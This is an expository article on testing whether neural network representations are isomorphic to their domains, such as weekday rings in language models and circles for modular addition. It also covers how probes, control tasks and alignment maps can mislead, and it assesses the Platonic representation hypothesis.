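# Testing whether neural network representations are isomorphic to their domain, and whether they converge as the Platonic representation hypothesis says

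## What it means for a representation to share the structure of its domain

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Each stage of this process produces a list of numbers, which researchers call a representation of the input. These representations often have regularities that no engineer put there. In several language models, for example, the representations of the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order.

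Researchers ask two questions about these regularities. The first is whether the relations among a network's representations match the relations among the things represented, so that the list for Tuesday is related to the list for Monday as Tuesday is to Monday. The second is whether separate networks, one trained only on images and one only on text, arrive at the same relations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they increasingly do, and that they are coming to share a model of reality. Both questions depend on what it means for two collections to have the same structure, which has an exact mathematical definition.

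### From an input to a vector

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and sends the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations. A list of activations is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. These vectors have 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024.

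A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each layer. "Monday" therefore has one vector per layer, and each depends on the words before it. Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f: X → ℝⁿ, which assigns a vector of n numbers to every input in a domain X. Researchers who report a finding about a representation have to specify which layer and which token f refers to.

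The way later layers process the output of earlier ones encourages a network to give related inputs related vectors, though nothing in the architecture requires it. A weighted sum measures how far a vector extends in one direction, so two vectors that are close together give almost the same sums, and the network tends to respond to both inputs in almost the same way. When two words call for similar predictions, giving them nearby vectors is a simple way to produce those predictions. A weighted sum can also extract information encoded in a direction. For example, if the vectors for historical years lie along a line from early to late, a single weighted sum can recover the year.

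Regularities in text can give a model's representations the structure of their domain. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, so March and May appear together about as often as June and August. They proved that in word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector, such symmetries govern the shapes the vectors form, including a circle for the months. Their predictions also matched large language models. When the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions, the geometry persisted even after they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together.

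### Structures and the maps between them

A relational structure is a set of items together with one or more named relations or operations on them. For example, the seven days of the week form a relational structure with the relation "is the day after", and a different one with the relation "comes next in the alphabet". Edelman and Shahbazi (2012), in *Renewing the respect for similarity*, recall a similar old point from psychology, that someone judging how similar two differently coloured weights are must first ask in what respect.

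Suppose f maps each item of structure A to an item of structure B, and a relation R in A is meant to correspond to a relation S in B. The table lists the kinds of map that matter for testing networks.

| Map | What f must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphism | If R(a, b), then S(f(a), f(b)). For operations, f(a ∘ b) = f(a) ∗ f(b) | Send every date in the year to its weekday. 5 May is the day after 4 May, and its weekday is the day after the other's weekday |
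| Isomorphism | f is one-to-one and onto, and R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) | Number the days 0 to 6, and let "add 1, with 0 after 6" stand for "the day after" |
| Isomorphism onto its image | As for an isomorphism, except that B may contain items that f never reaches | Place the seven days at seven points of a plane |
| Order-preserving map | a < b if and only if f(a) < f(b) | The logarithm to base 10 sends 1, 10 and 1,000 to 0, 1 and 3 |
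| Isometry | f is onto, and the distance from f(a) to f(b) equals the distance from a to b | Turn a paper map on a table: the distances between its towns stay as they were |

A homomorphism need only preserve relations in one direction, and it may map several items to one. For example, a map from dates to weekdays sends every Monday in the year to the same weekday. It also sends 12 May to the weekday after that of 4 May, although the dates are eight days apart, so the weekdays don't determine how far apart the dates are. Rizza (2025) calls a map that preserves relations in both directions a "strong homomorphism". In measurement theory, which Suppes and Zinnes surveyed in 1963, a "representation" is a strong homomorphism from some trait into the numbers.

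Rizza's example of a strong homomorphism is an ordering. Applying any strictly increasing function to the numbers preserves their order but can change the spacing between them. A network whose vectors put the years of the twentieth century in the right order may therefore still place the years of the 1920s close together and those of the 1980s far apart.

A map can preserve distances to different degrees. From the weakest requirement to the strictest, it may keep different items distinct, preserve each item's nearest neighbour, preserve the rank order of all the distances, or preserve the distances themselves. Two researchers who both write "the same structure" may have different requirements in mind. Real activations are noisy, so no network satisfies the equations in the table exactly. A tester can only measure how closely they hold, and for which relation.

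### The week round a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used a formula that puts the week on a circle. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and send day a to the point

circle(a) = [cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)].

This gives seven points, each about 51.4 degrees from the next. They run anticlockwise on the usual axes, but mirroring the picture makes them run clockwise without affecting the argument. One seventh of a turn clockwise then takes each day's point to the next day's, including Sunday's to Monday's. One day is the day after another exactly when its point is one step clockwise from the other's, so the map is an isomorphism onto its image. The map also preserves an operation, since "n days later" becomes "n steps clockwise".

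The map from days of the week to points on the circle is also an isometry, with the right distances. If the distance between two days is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the week, and the distance between two points is the length of the shorter arc on a circle of circumference 7, then neighbouring days are 1 apart in both structures, and Monday and Thursday are 3 apart in both. Straight-line distances across the circle preserve only the rank order. On a circle of radius 1, they are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 for one, two and three days, so they are not proportional to the number of days.

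Now keep the same seven points and hand them out in alphabetical order.

| Day | Place in the calendar ring | Place in the alphabetical ring | Clockwise steps to the following day in the alphabetical ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Thursday | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Friday | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Saturday | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sunday | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The day can be read from the vectors equally well in both rings. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen variable from the activations. The seven points are the corners of a regular heptagon, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. A probe with one such line for each day scores 100 per cent on either ring.

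In the calendar ring, "one step clockwise" means "the day after" for all seven days, but in the alphabetical ring it does so only for Tuesday and Saturday. The calendar ring also allows a kind of inference that the alphabetical ring does not. Repeating the step that leads from Monday to Tuesday, this time starting from Tuesday, leads to Wednesday in the calendar ring but to Saturday in the alphabetical ring.

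Information can be decodable from vectors that don't preserve the structure of the domain. It is decodable if some function recovers it from the vectors, which only requires that different days have different vectors. To preserve structure, a relation among the vectors must match a relation among the days. If the vectors form a ring in alphabetical order, a sufficiently flexible probe could still output the correct following day by storing seven separate answers, but the order of the week would then be in the probe, and the vectors would only identify the days.

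A probe can supply the structure in a less obvious way. Suppose the vectors for the seven days point in seven independent directions, with no order among them. A linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane, so a researcher who trains a linear probe to output circle(a) will get a perfect calendar ring from vectors that contain none. Engels and colleagues guarded against such overfitting by first reducing the activations to their top five principal components, the five directions along which they vary most. With only five numbers per day, a linear probe can't place all seven days at arbitrary points.

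Seven days can be placed on seven points around a circle in 5,040 ways. In seven of these, the rotations of calendar order, one step clockwise always leads to the next day, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 720 chance of preserving that relation. This probability is meaningful only if the tester chooses the relation beforehand, because an alphabetical arrangement also preserves an order, and one can make up a relation to fit any arrangement.

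Language models do have the calendar ring, or something close to it. Engels and colleagues looked for it with a method that did not specify in advance what to find. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a vector into a sum of a few recurring directions, then grouped similar directions and inspected the groups. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group held the days of the week in order around a circle and another held the months. They also found circles in Llama 3 8B when they gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

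Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked the order of the weekdays without a probe. They averaged the activations for each weekday over many prompts and computed the shortest round trip through the seven centroids in the full activation space. The trip followed the calendar every time they fitted a ring, across three models. Seven points allow 360 different round trips, so this is strong evidence that the models preserve which day is next to which. They preserve even spacing only roughly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angles between neighbouring days ranged from 44 to 60 degrees, whereas in an even ring they would all be 51.4. The representation is therefore close to an isomorphism for the cyclic order, but only roughly an isometry.

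Averaging hides how much the vector for a single day moves with context. Gupta and colleagues also took excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, and the vectors for the same day scattered widely, with a spread of 0.65 of the ring's radius, when neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart. They then replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven clean clusters appeared. The preceding words therefore mostly shift all seven days together, without changing how the days lie relative to one another.

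How far the match extends depends on what the domain is. It might be seven days, or it might be continuous time, with Monday evening partway between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues leaned towards continuous time, because the phrases "very early on" and "very late on" moved a weekday's vector slightly towards the day before or the day after. Gupta and colleagues measured such shifts with clock times and found that they were at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vectors by similar amounts. Almost all the variation among clock hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring. On this evidence, the ring shares the structure of seven items in cyclic order, but the match does not extend to the hours in between.

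A network can also preserve a structure without relying on it. GPT-2 has the ring of weekdays, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", and random guessing would get about 7. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

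### Matching the domain and matching another network

The weekday ring shows how one network's representation matches its domain. We can't test whether two networks match each other by comparing their vectors number by number, because their dimensions don't generally correspond. GPT-2's vector for Monday has 768 numbers and Llama's has 4,096, and even two networks of the same size can use their dimensions in unrelated ways.

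In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that researchers compare the relations among mental representations with the relations among the objects they represent, instead of looking for a likeness between each object and its representation. They called a match between these relations a second-order isomorphism. The representation of a square need not be square, they argued, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. Under a first-order isomorphism, each representation would resemble its own object. Edelman and Shahbazi object that this resemblance only postpones the problem of making sense of the world.

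The same idea applies between two networks, or between a network and a brain. Neuroscientists tabulate how dissimilar a brain region's responses are for every pair of stimuli, build the same table for a computational model, and correlate the two tables. *The topology of representational geometry* calls this procedure second-order isomorphism. That uses the word loosely, because a strict isomorphism either holds or does not, while a correlation of, say, 0.4 between two tables measures how similar they are.

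For neural networks, Huh and colleagues summarise a representation by its kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The size of the table depends on the number of inputs and not on the length of the vectors, and rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves it unchanged. Two networks are aligned to the extent that their kernels agree on corresponding inputs. On their project page, Huh and colleagues give the example of fruit. If a text network and an image network are aligned, the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar in the text network as pictures of an apple and an orange are in the image network. Researchers have many ways of scoring such agreement, and the scores can differ a good deal.

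If two networks are both isomorphic to the week for the relation "is the day after", they must be isomorphic to each other, because each vector in one can be matched to the vector for the same day in the other. But two networks can be isomorphic to each other without being isomorphic to the week. For example, both could arrange the days alphabetically around the same ring. Every distance in one would equal the corresponding distance in the other, their kernels would be identical, and any sensible score would show perfect alignment. Yet in both networks, moving one step clockwise would give the wrong next day for five of the seven days.

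Researchers still compare networks with each other because this is easier than comparing a network with its domain. Testing a network against its domain requires writing down the domain's relations, which is easy for weekdays but infeasible for photographs of everyday life. Comparing two networks requires only corresponding inputs, such as pictures and their captions.

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They build on the possibility that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, which Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak in 2021 called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Huh and colleagues add that this common representation reflects the reality behind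 the data, which they take to be the joint probability distribution over events in the world, roughly how likely events are to occur together. Images and captions are then two projections of the same events, like the shadows in Plato's cave. Most of the evidence in their paper is of agreement between networks. Inferring from this that the networks represent reality requires further assumptions about how events give rise to data, because networks can also come to agree through overlapping training text or a similar design.

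## Stating the claim so that a test can fail

The claim that a network's representation is isomorphic to its domain rules out almost nothing unless it specifies which relations the representation preserves. If the network gives each item its own vector, then for any relation among the items, some relation among the vectors will match it. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928, in a dispute with Bertrand Russell about physics. The replies to Newman amount to decisions a tester has to make before looking at any activations.

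### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we never perceive physical events directly and can infer only their structure. We know that some relation arranges them in a certain pattern, but we don't know what the relation is. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this leaves us knowing only how many events there are. He took "same structure" in the sense of an isomorphism. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between every two who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and friendships. Since the relation can be of any kind, one can always find a relation that fits. The proof takes two lines:

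1. Let D be a domain with a relation R, let V be any set with the same number of members, and let f be any one-to-one map from D onto V.
2. Define a relation S on V so that S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds. Then f is an isomorphism, by the definition of S.

Arranging the days of the week alphabetically in a ring puts Monday to Sunday at places 1, 5, 6, 4, 0, 2 and 3. If we define a relation S on these places by copying "is followed by" from the week, S links 1 to 5, 5 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 0, 0 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. With S as its relation, the ring is isomorphic to the week. The same method makes seven random vectors from an untrained network isomorphic to the week, and also to the seven notes of a major scale.

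Newman showed that it doesn't help to exclude relations that, like S, are only lists of pairs. He called these relations "fictitious", and pointed out that once the members of a set have names, one can define a real relation through the names. His example used four events called a, α, β and γ, and the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets". For a network, the equivalent would be "is the vector the network computes for the following day". That is a real relation among vectors, but its order comes from the calendar.

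Another reply is that only important relations count. Newman answered that Russell could not tell which relations were important, since on Russell's theory we know only which events they link. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem in 1928 and proposed treating "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that we can experience, as a basic concept of logic. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman and call it absurd to treat this concept as pure logic. They also quote the letter in which Russell conceded that his statements had been "either false or trivial". Russell added that he had always assumed we can perceive one of the relations, co-punctuality (roughly, overlapping in space and time). According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, this assumption is enough to give claims about structure some empirical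 content.

To avoid singling out relations, Melia and Saatsi later proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the claim. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their solution in effect requires the restriction on relations they had rejected. Newman seems right that a claim about structure is informative when it concerns a relation we already know.

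Someone testing a network has an advantage over Russell because they can measure every distance and angle among the vectors. They can define "one step clockwise" without referring to days, so whether it matches "the day after" has to be checked. In the alphabetical ring, it does not match.

### Naming the relations on both sides

The usual candidates for the relation between vectors are distance, direction and order. If the relation is distance, similar items should have nearby vectors. If it is direction, the step from one vector to another should be the same wherever the same relation holds between the items, as when "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If it is order, the items need only come in the right sequence along a line or ring. These relations are natural candidates because the weighted sums in later layers depend on them, but whether a given network uses them needs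 a separate test.

The domain also has several relations that a network could match. A network might put Saturday and Sunday together, far from the other five days. It would then match the division into working days and weekend but not the cyclic order. For colours, the chosen relation might be how similar they look to people. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues compared the similarities between language models' activations for colour words with the similarities between the colours in a standard coordinate system for perceived colour. They found a modest but statistically significant match.

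### Choosing which maps to allow

Researchers usually compare a representation with a domain, or with another representation, by fitting an alignment map from one to the other. A good fit is weaker evidence of similarity when the map has more freedom. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the classes of map that researchers commonly allow, which make up the first four rows below. X is a matrix of activations with one row for each item.

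| Permitted map | Definition | What it always preserves | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | X → XP, where P reorders the columns | All distances and angles, and each neuron's own responses | The same neurons, in a different order |
| Rotation or reflection | X → XQ, where QᵀQ = I | All distances and angles | An isometry on these items |
| Rotation with scaling | X → aXQ, where a > 0 | Angles and ratios of distances | The same shape at another size |
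| Invertible linear | X → XA, where A has an inverse | Straight lines and equal steps, but in general neither distances nor angles | The same information is available to weighted sums, provided there are many more items than dimensions |
| Order-preserving on distances | One pair is closer than another before the map exactly when it is closer after it | The ranking of all the distances | The same judgements of which pairs are more alike |
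| Arbitrary one-to-one | Different items go to different points | Only that the items are distinct | The same number of items |

Researchers usually also allow a shift, which adds the same vector to every row and leaves distances unchanged. Rotations with scaling belong to both classes in the next two table rows. Neither of those classes contains the other. For example, squashing a circle into an ellipse is a linear map, but it changes which points are closest.

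The right class of transformations depends on what the tester considers irrelevant. Most researchers treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary, so they allow at least permutations. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that if each dimension has a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", then allowing even rotations is too lenient. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for allowing all invertible linear maps, because the next layer of a network could undo any of them without changing the output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that training is sensitive to such maps. They also noted that networks trained from different random starting points have similar distances between examples, which a comparison that allows every invertible linear map ignores.

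Kornblith and colleagues also proved a linear counterpart of Newman's theorem. Suppose tables X and Y each have n linearly independent rows, one per item, with p numbers in each row and p at least n. Adding p − n further independent rows to each table makes square, invertible tables X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y exactly. An invertible linear map can therefore take seven independent weekday vectors of 4,096 numbers each exactly to any other seven independent vectors of the same length, even if the days are shuffled.

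Invertible linear maps are restrictive in a plane. They keep the corners of a polygon in the same order around the edge, or reverse that order, so they can't turn the alphabetical ring into the calendar ring. A tester who reports a good linear fit should therefore also report the number of items and dimensions.

Preserving only the order of distances is a weak requirement for seven items, but it becomes strict as the number of items grows. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) recounts a proof that when points fill a region of ordinary space, the order of their distances fixes their shape up to rotation, shift and scaling. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) cautions that this doesn't automatically carry over to points on a sphere, which is where vectors lie after a researcher rescales them all to the same length.

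The difficulty applies to computations as well as structures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

### Tolerated error, rivals and held-out items

No real network will fit exactly, so the tester must say how large an error still counts as a match, and over which cases. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, did this for networks that process satellite images of tropical cyclones. They call a representation structurally isomorphic to a storm if

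z = Ay + ε,

where z is the network's vector, y lists physical quantities such as central pressure and wind speed, A is a single linear map that loses none of those quantities, and ε is an error that must stay small in every kind of storm. The score is the error in the worst kind of storm, and the tester sets the limit.

A map between the networks' vectors and storm pressure, fitted on storms recorded by all but one weather agency, did well on storms from the agency left out. But storms below 980 hectopascals look almost the same from above even when their pressures differ (905 and 915, for example), and the networks gave them similar vectors. An average over all storms would have hidden this failure, because most recorded storms are moderate, with pressures near 1,000 hectopascals. Leaving out an agency mainly changes who recorded the storms. A test of whether the vectors track pressure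 needs storms that differ in pressure and little else.

The weekdays show why some items must be left out of the fitting. Even if the seven vectors are all perpendicular to one another, with no order among them, a linear probe can place six of the days perfectly on a calendar circle. The simplest map that does so sends the seventh day to the centre of the circle, equally far from all seven places. If the vectors already form a calendar ring in a plane, Monday and Tuesday alone determine the linear map, and the other five days then land in their correct places.

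A good fit on held-out items doesn't show which structure the representation matches. Williams points out that a match with one structure may be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with another, similar structure. For example, the vectors for colour words might follow the way people use those words in text, and resemble perceived colour only because word use does. The tester should therefore name the rival structures and look at items whose relative positions differ between them. June and July are neighbours both in the calendar and in the alphabetical list of months, so finding them close together doesn't show which order the representation follows. April and August are a better test because they are neighbours in the alphabetical list but four months apart in the calendar.

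### What a probe's accuracy shows

Many claims that a network represents something rest on the accuracy of a probe. High accuracy on new examples shows only that vectors and labels are correlated, since a probe can also read the days perfectly from the alphabetical ring. The probe itself may also have learned the task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to expose such a probe. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a text one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that it kept wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always be a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its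 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have learned almost any assignment of labels to words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units left its accuracy on real parts of speech almost unchanged at 97.2 and lowered its accuracy on random ones to 80.6. Hewitt and Liang also ran the linear probe on an untrained network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input, and it reached 96.3 per cent on real parts of speech. Much of the accuracy on real parts of speech therefore requires little more than knowing which word is which.

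Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language because they give each word a single label, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

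Control tasks remain standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends them. Many researchers now use a simpler version and shuffle the labels of the examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task and about 0.33 after shuffling. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each example gets its own random label, there is no pattern to carry over to new examples and almost any probe will score at chance. In Hewitt and Liang's version, a word has the same label each time it occurs, so a probe that memorises labels will score above chance on the control task.

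*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) similarly argues that controls that sit at chance by construction are no evidence on their own, because they cannot fail. It probed video models for whether they had seen enough of a video to answer a question, and compared the probes with predictors that might have succeeded. One predictor used only brightness, contrast and motion, and scored between 0.58 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The weakest model result beat its baseline by 0.16, which supports the claim better than any shuffle control does. *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. It adds that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer.

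The number of shuffles also matters, because it limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared real word categories with 20 random sets of tokens, matched for frequency, length and other properties. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 21, or about 0.048, so even if the real categories beat every random set, the result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

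The same idea gives a control for structure. We can train the linear probe to output the calendar ring, and then the alphabetical ring, from the same vectors. If the vectors point in seven independent directions, the probe will produce both rings perfectly. If they form a calendar ring in a plane, it will reproduce that ring exactly but account for only 41 per cent of the variance in the alphabetical ring. The average for rings with the days in random order is 33 per cent.

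### From a vague claim to a testable one

A vague claim might read: "Llama-3.1-8B has an internal calendar that mirrors the year." Almost any result would be compatible with it. A testable version fixes every choice before the tester computes anything:

| Choice | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Items and vectors | The twelve months. For each, the activations at layer 10 on the last token of the month's name, averaged over 100 prompts written in advance |
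| Relation among the vectors | The angle between two months, as seen from the centre of a ring |
| Relation in the domain | The number of months from one to the other, at 30 degrees a month |
| Permitted maps | Project onto the plane in which the fitted months vary most, then rotate, reflect, shift and scale onto a calendar circle |
| Held-out items | February, May, August and November, which play no part in choosing the plane or fitting the map |
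| Tolerated error | Each held-out month lands within 15 degrees of its place, half the gap between neighbouring months |
| Rivals | Alphabetical order, order of frequency in text, and 999 random orders, all fitted in the same way. The calendar must give the smallest error on the held-out months |

The claim is false if a single held-out month lands outside its limit, or if any rival order does as well as the calendar. The result also depends on which months are held out. Suppose the model groups the months into four seasons and puts all the months of a season at one point, so that December, January and February coincide. The map would then put February about 45 degrees from its place, and the claim would fail. If the tester had instead held out the middle month of each season (January, April, July and October), all four would have landed exactly where the calendar puts them.

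## Comparing a network with a domain whose structure is known

To test a network against its domain, a researcher writes down the domain's items and relations, records the network's vector for each item, fits a restricted alignment map on some of the items, and checks whether the relations hold for the rest. If the domain has an operation, such as addition, the researcher also checks whether performing it on the items always corresponds to the same change in the vectors. Researchers have done this most completely for arithmetic, whose structure is known exactly. Board games, maps and storms are harder to test, and the results for them are weaker.

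### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The formula that placed the weekdays on a circle extends to the numbers from 0 to p − 1:

fₖ(x) = [cos(2πkx/p), sin(2πkx/p)],

where k, the frequency, is a whole number from 1 to p − 1. Adding b to x turns its point through an angle of 2πkb/p, whatever x is. If R(b) stands for that rotation, then

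fₖ(x + b) = R(b) fₖ(x), and R(a)R(b) = R(a + b).

Adding a full turn to an angle gives the same point on the circle, just as adding a multiple of p to a number gives the same remainder when divided by p. The table gives the angles for p = 7 at two frequencies, and its last column is about multiplication.

| x | Angle for k = 1 | Angle for k = 2 | Power of 3 that equals x, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
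| 0 | 0° | 0° | none |
| 1 | 51.4° | 102.9° | 0 |
| 2 | 102.9° | 205.7° | 2 |
| 3 | 154.3° | 308.6° | 1 |
| 4 | 205.7° | 51.4° | 4 |
| 5 | 257.1° | 154.3° | 5 |
| 6 | 308.6° | 257.1° | 3 |

For k = 1, the angles of 3 and 5 add up to 411.4 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4, the angle of 1. For k = 2, they add up to 462.9 degrees, which leaves 102.9, the angle of 1 at this frequency. The order around the circle is now 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so 0 and 1 are no longer neighbours. Adding 1 still turns every number by the same angle, whereas moving to the next day in the alphabetical ring of weekdays does not always produce the same turn.

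When p is prime, each of these frequencies maps every number to its own point, so the map is an isomorphism onto its image. When p is composite, some frequencies map several numbers to the same point. On a 12-hour clock with k = 3, for example, 0, 4 and 8 share a point, so the map is only a homomorphism.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, and found such circles in it. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to answer the others correctly too.

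The researchers broke the network's vectors for the 113 numbers down into waves of different frequencies. Any table of numbers can be broken down this way, so the evidence is how few waves the network needed. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size, and the later layers used only five of those.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network's representation preserves addition. If the network adds by rotating, some directions in its hidden layer should vary as the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113. They found ten such directions, two for each of five frequencies k, and the predicted wave explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along each. The network then scores each candidate answer c with a sum of terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct sum. This formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

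Using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong ones. Modulo 7, with k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.62. With k = 1, 2 and 3 together, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong one scores −0.5. Modulo 113, with a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998.

This network's representation is therefore very nearly an isomorphism onto its image, and it preserves an operation as well as the positions of the items. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

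A tester who specifies the wrong operation can miss a structure that the network has. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows this for networks that learn to multiply modulo p. As with addition, their vectors need only a few frequencies, provided the waves are defined on exponents instead of the numbers themselves. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents: 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. Multiplying these six numbers therefore has the same structure as adding modulo 6. Earlier analyses used the waves suited to addition and found every frequency, which made multiplication seem to require a messier algorithm.

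### Whether networks add in the same way

Networks that place numbers on the same circle may still add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, and both put the numbers on circles. One used normal attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, and seemed to add angles, which they called the Clock algorithm. The other had its attention held constant and seemed to take the midpoint between the points for the two numbers being added. They called this the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints lie all over the inside of the circle, like toppings.

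All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the midpoint's direction indicates the sum. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses midpoints therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent when they left it three. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores on a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

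Both networks preserve addition in their input vectors. In the Clock algorithm, the next layer maps all pairs with the same sum to one point, so it contains a copy of the 59 sums. In the Pizza algorithm, pairs with the same sum lie along a line, and no such copy appears until a later layer. Whether a network's representation is isomorphic to the sums can therefore depend on the layer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They start from the finding that each neuron in the first hidden layer receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, and prove that the neurons of one frequency then trace one of two shapes. If the two waves are in step, the shape is a disc made up of the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm. If the waves are independent, it is a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the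 points for a and b separate. The disc is a linear projection of the torus. They also examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the disc in both, with two dimensions explaining over 99 per cent of the variance.

This is good evidence that the supposed Clock network also works with midpoints in its first hidden layer. But the two published networks differ in their outputs. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the supposed Clock network 0.85 on an index from 0 to 1. A higher value means that the score for the right answer depends less on the gap between a and b.

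For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identified shapes by counting their holes. A circle has one loop, a disc has none, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed void. These counts are weaker evidence of shared structure than showing that the representation preserves an operation such as addition. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) points out that a sphere joined to two circles has the same counts as a torus. A circle has one loop whatever order the numbers are arranged in around it, so the count can't distinguish a circle that preserves addition from one that doesn't.

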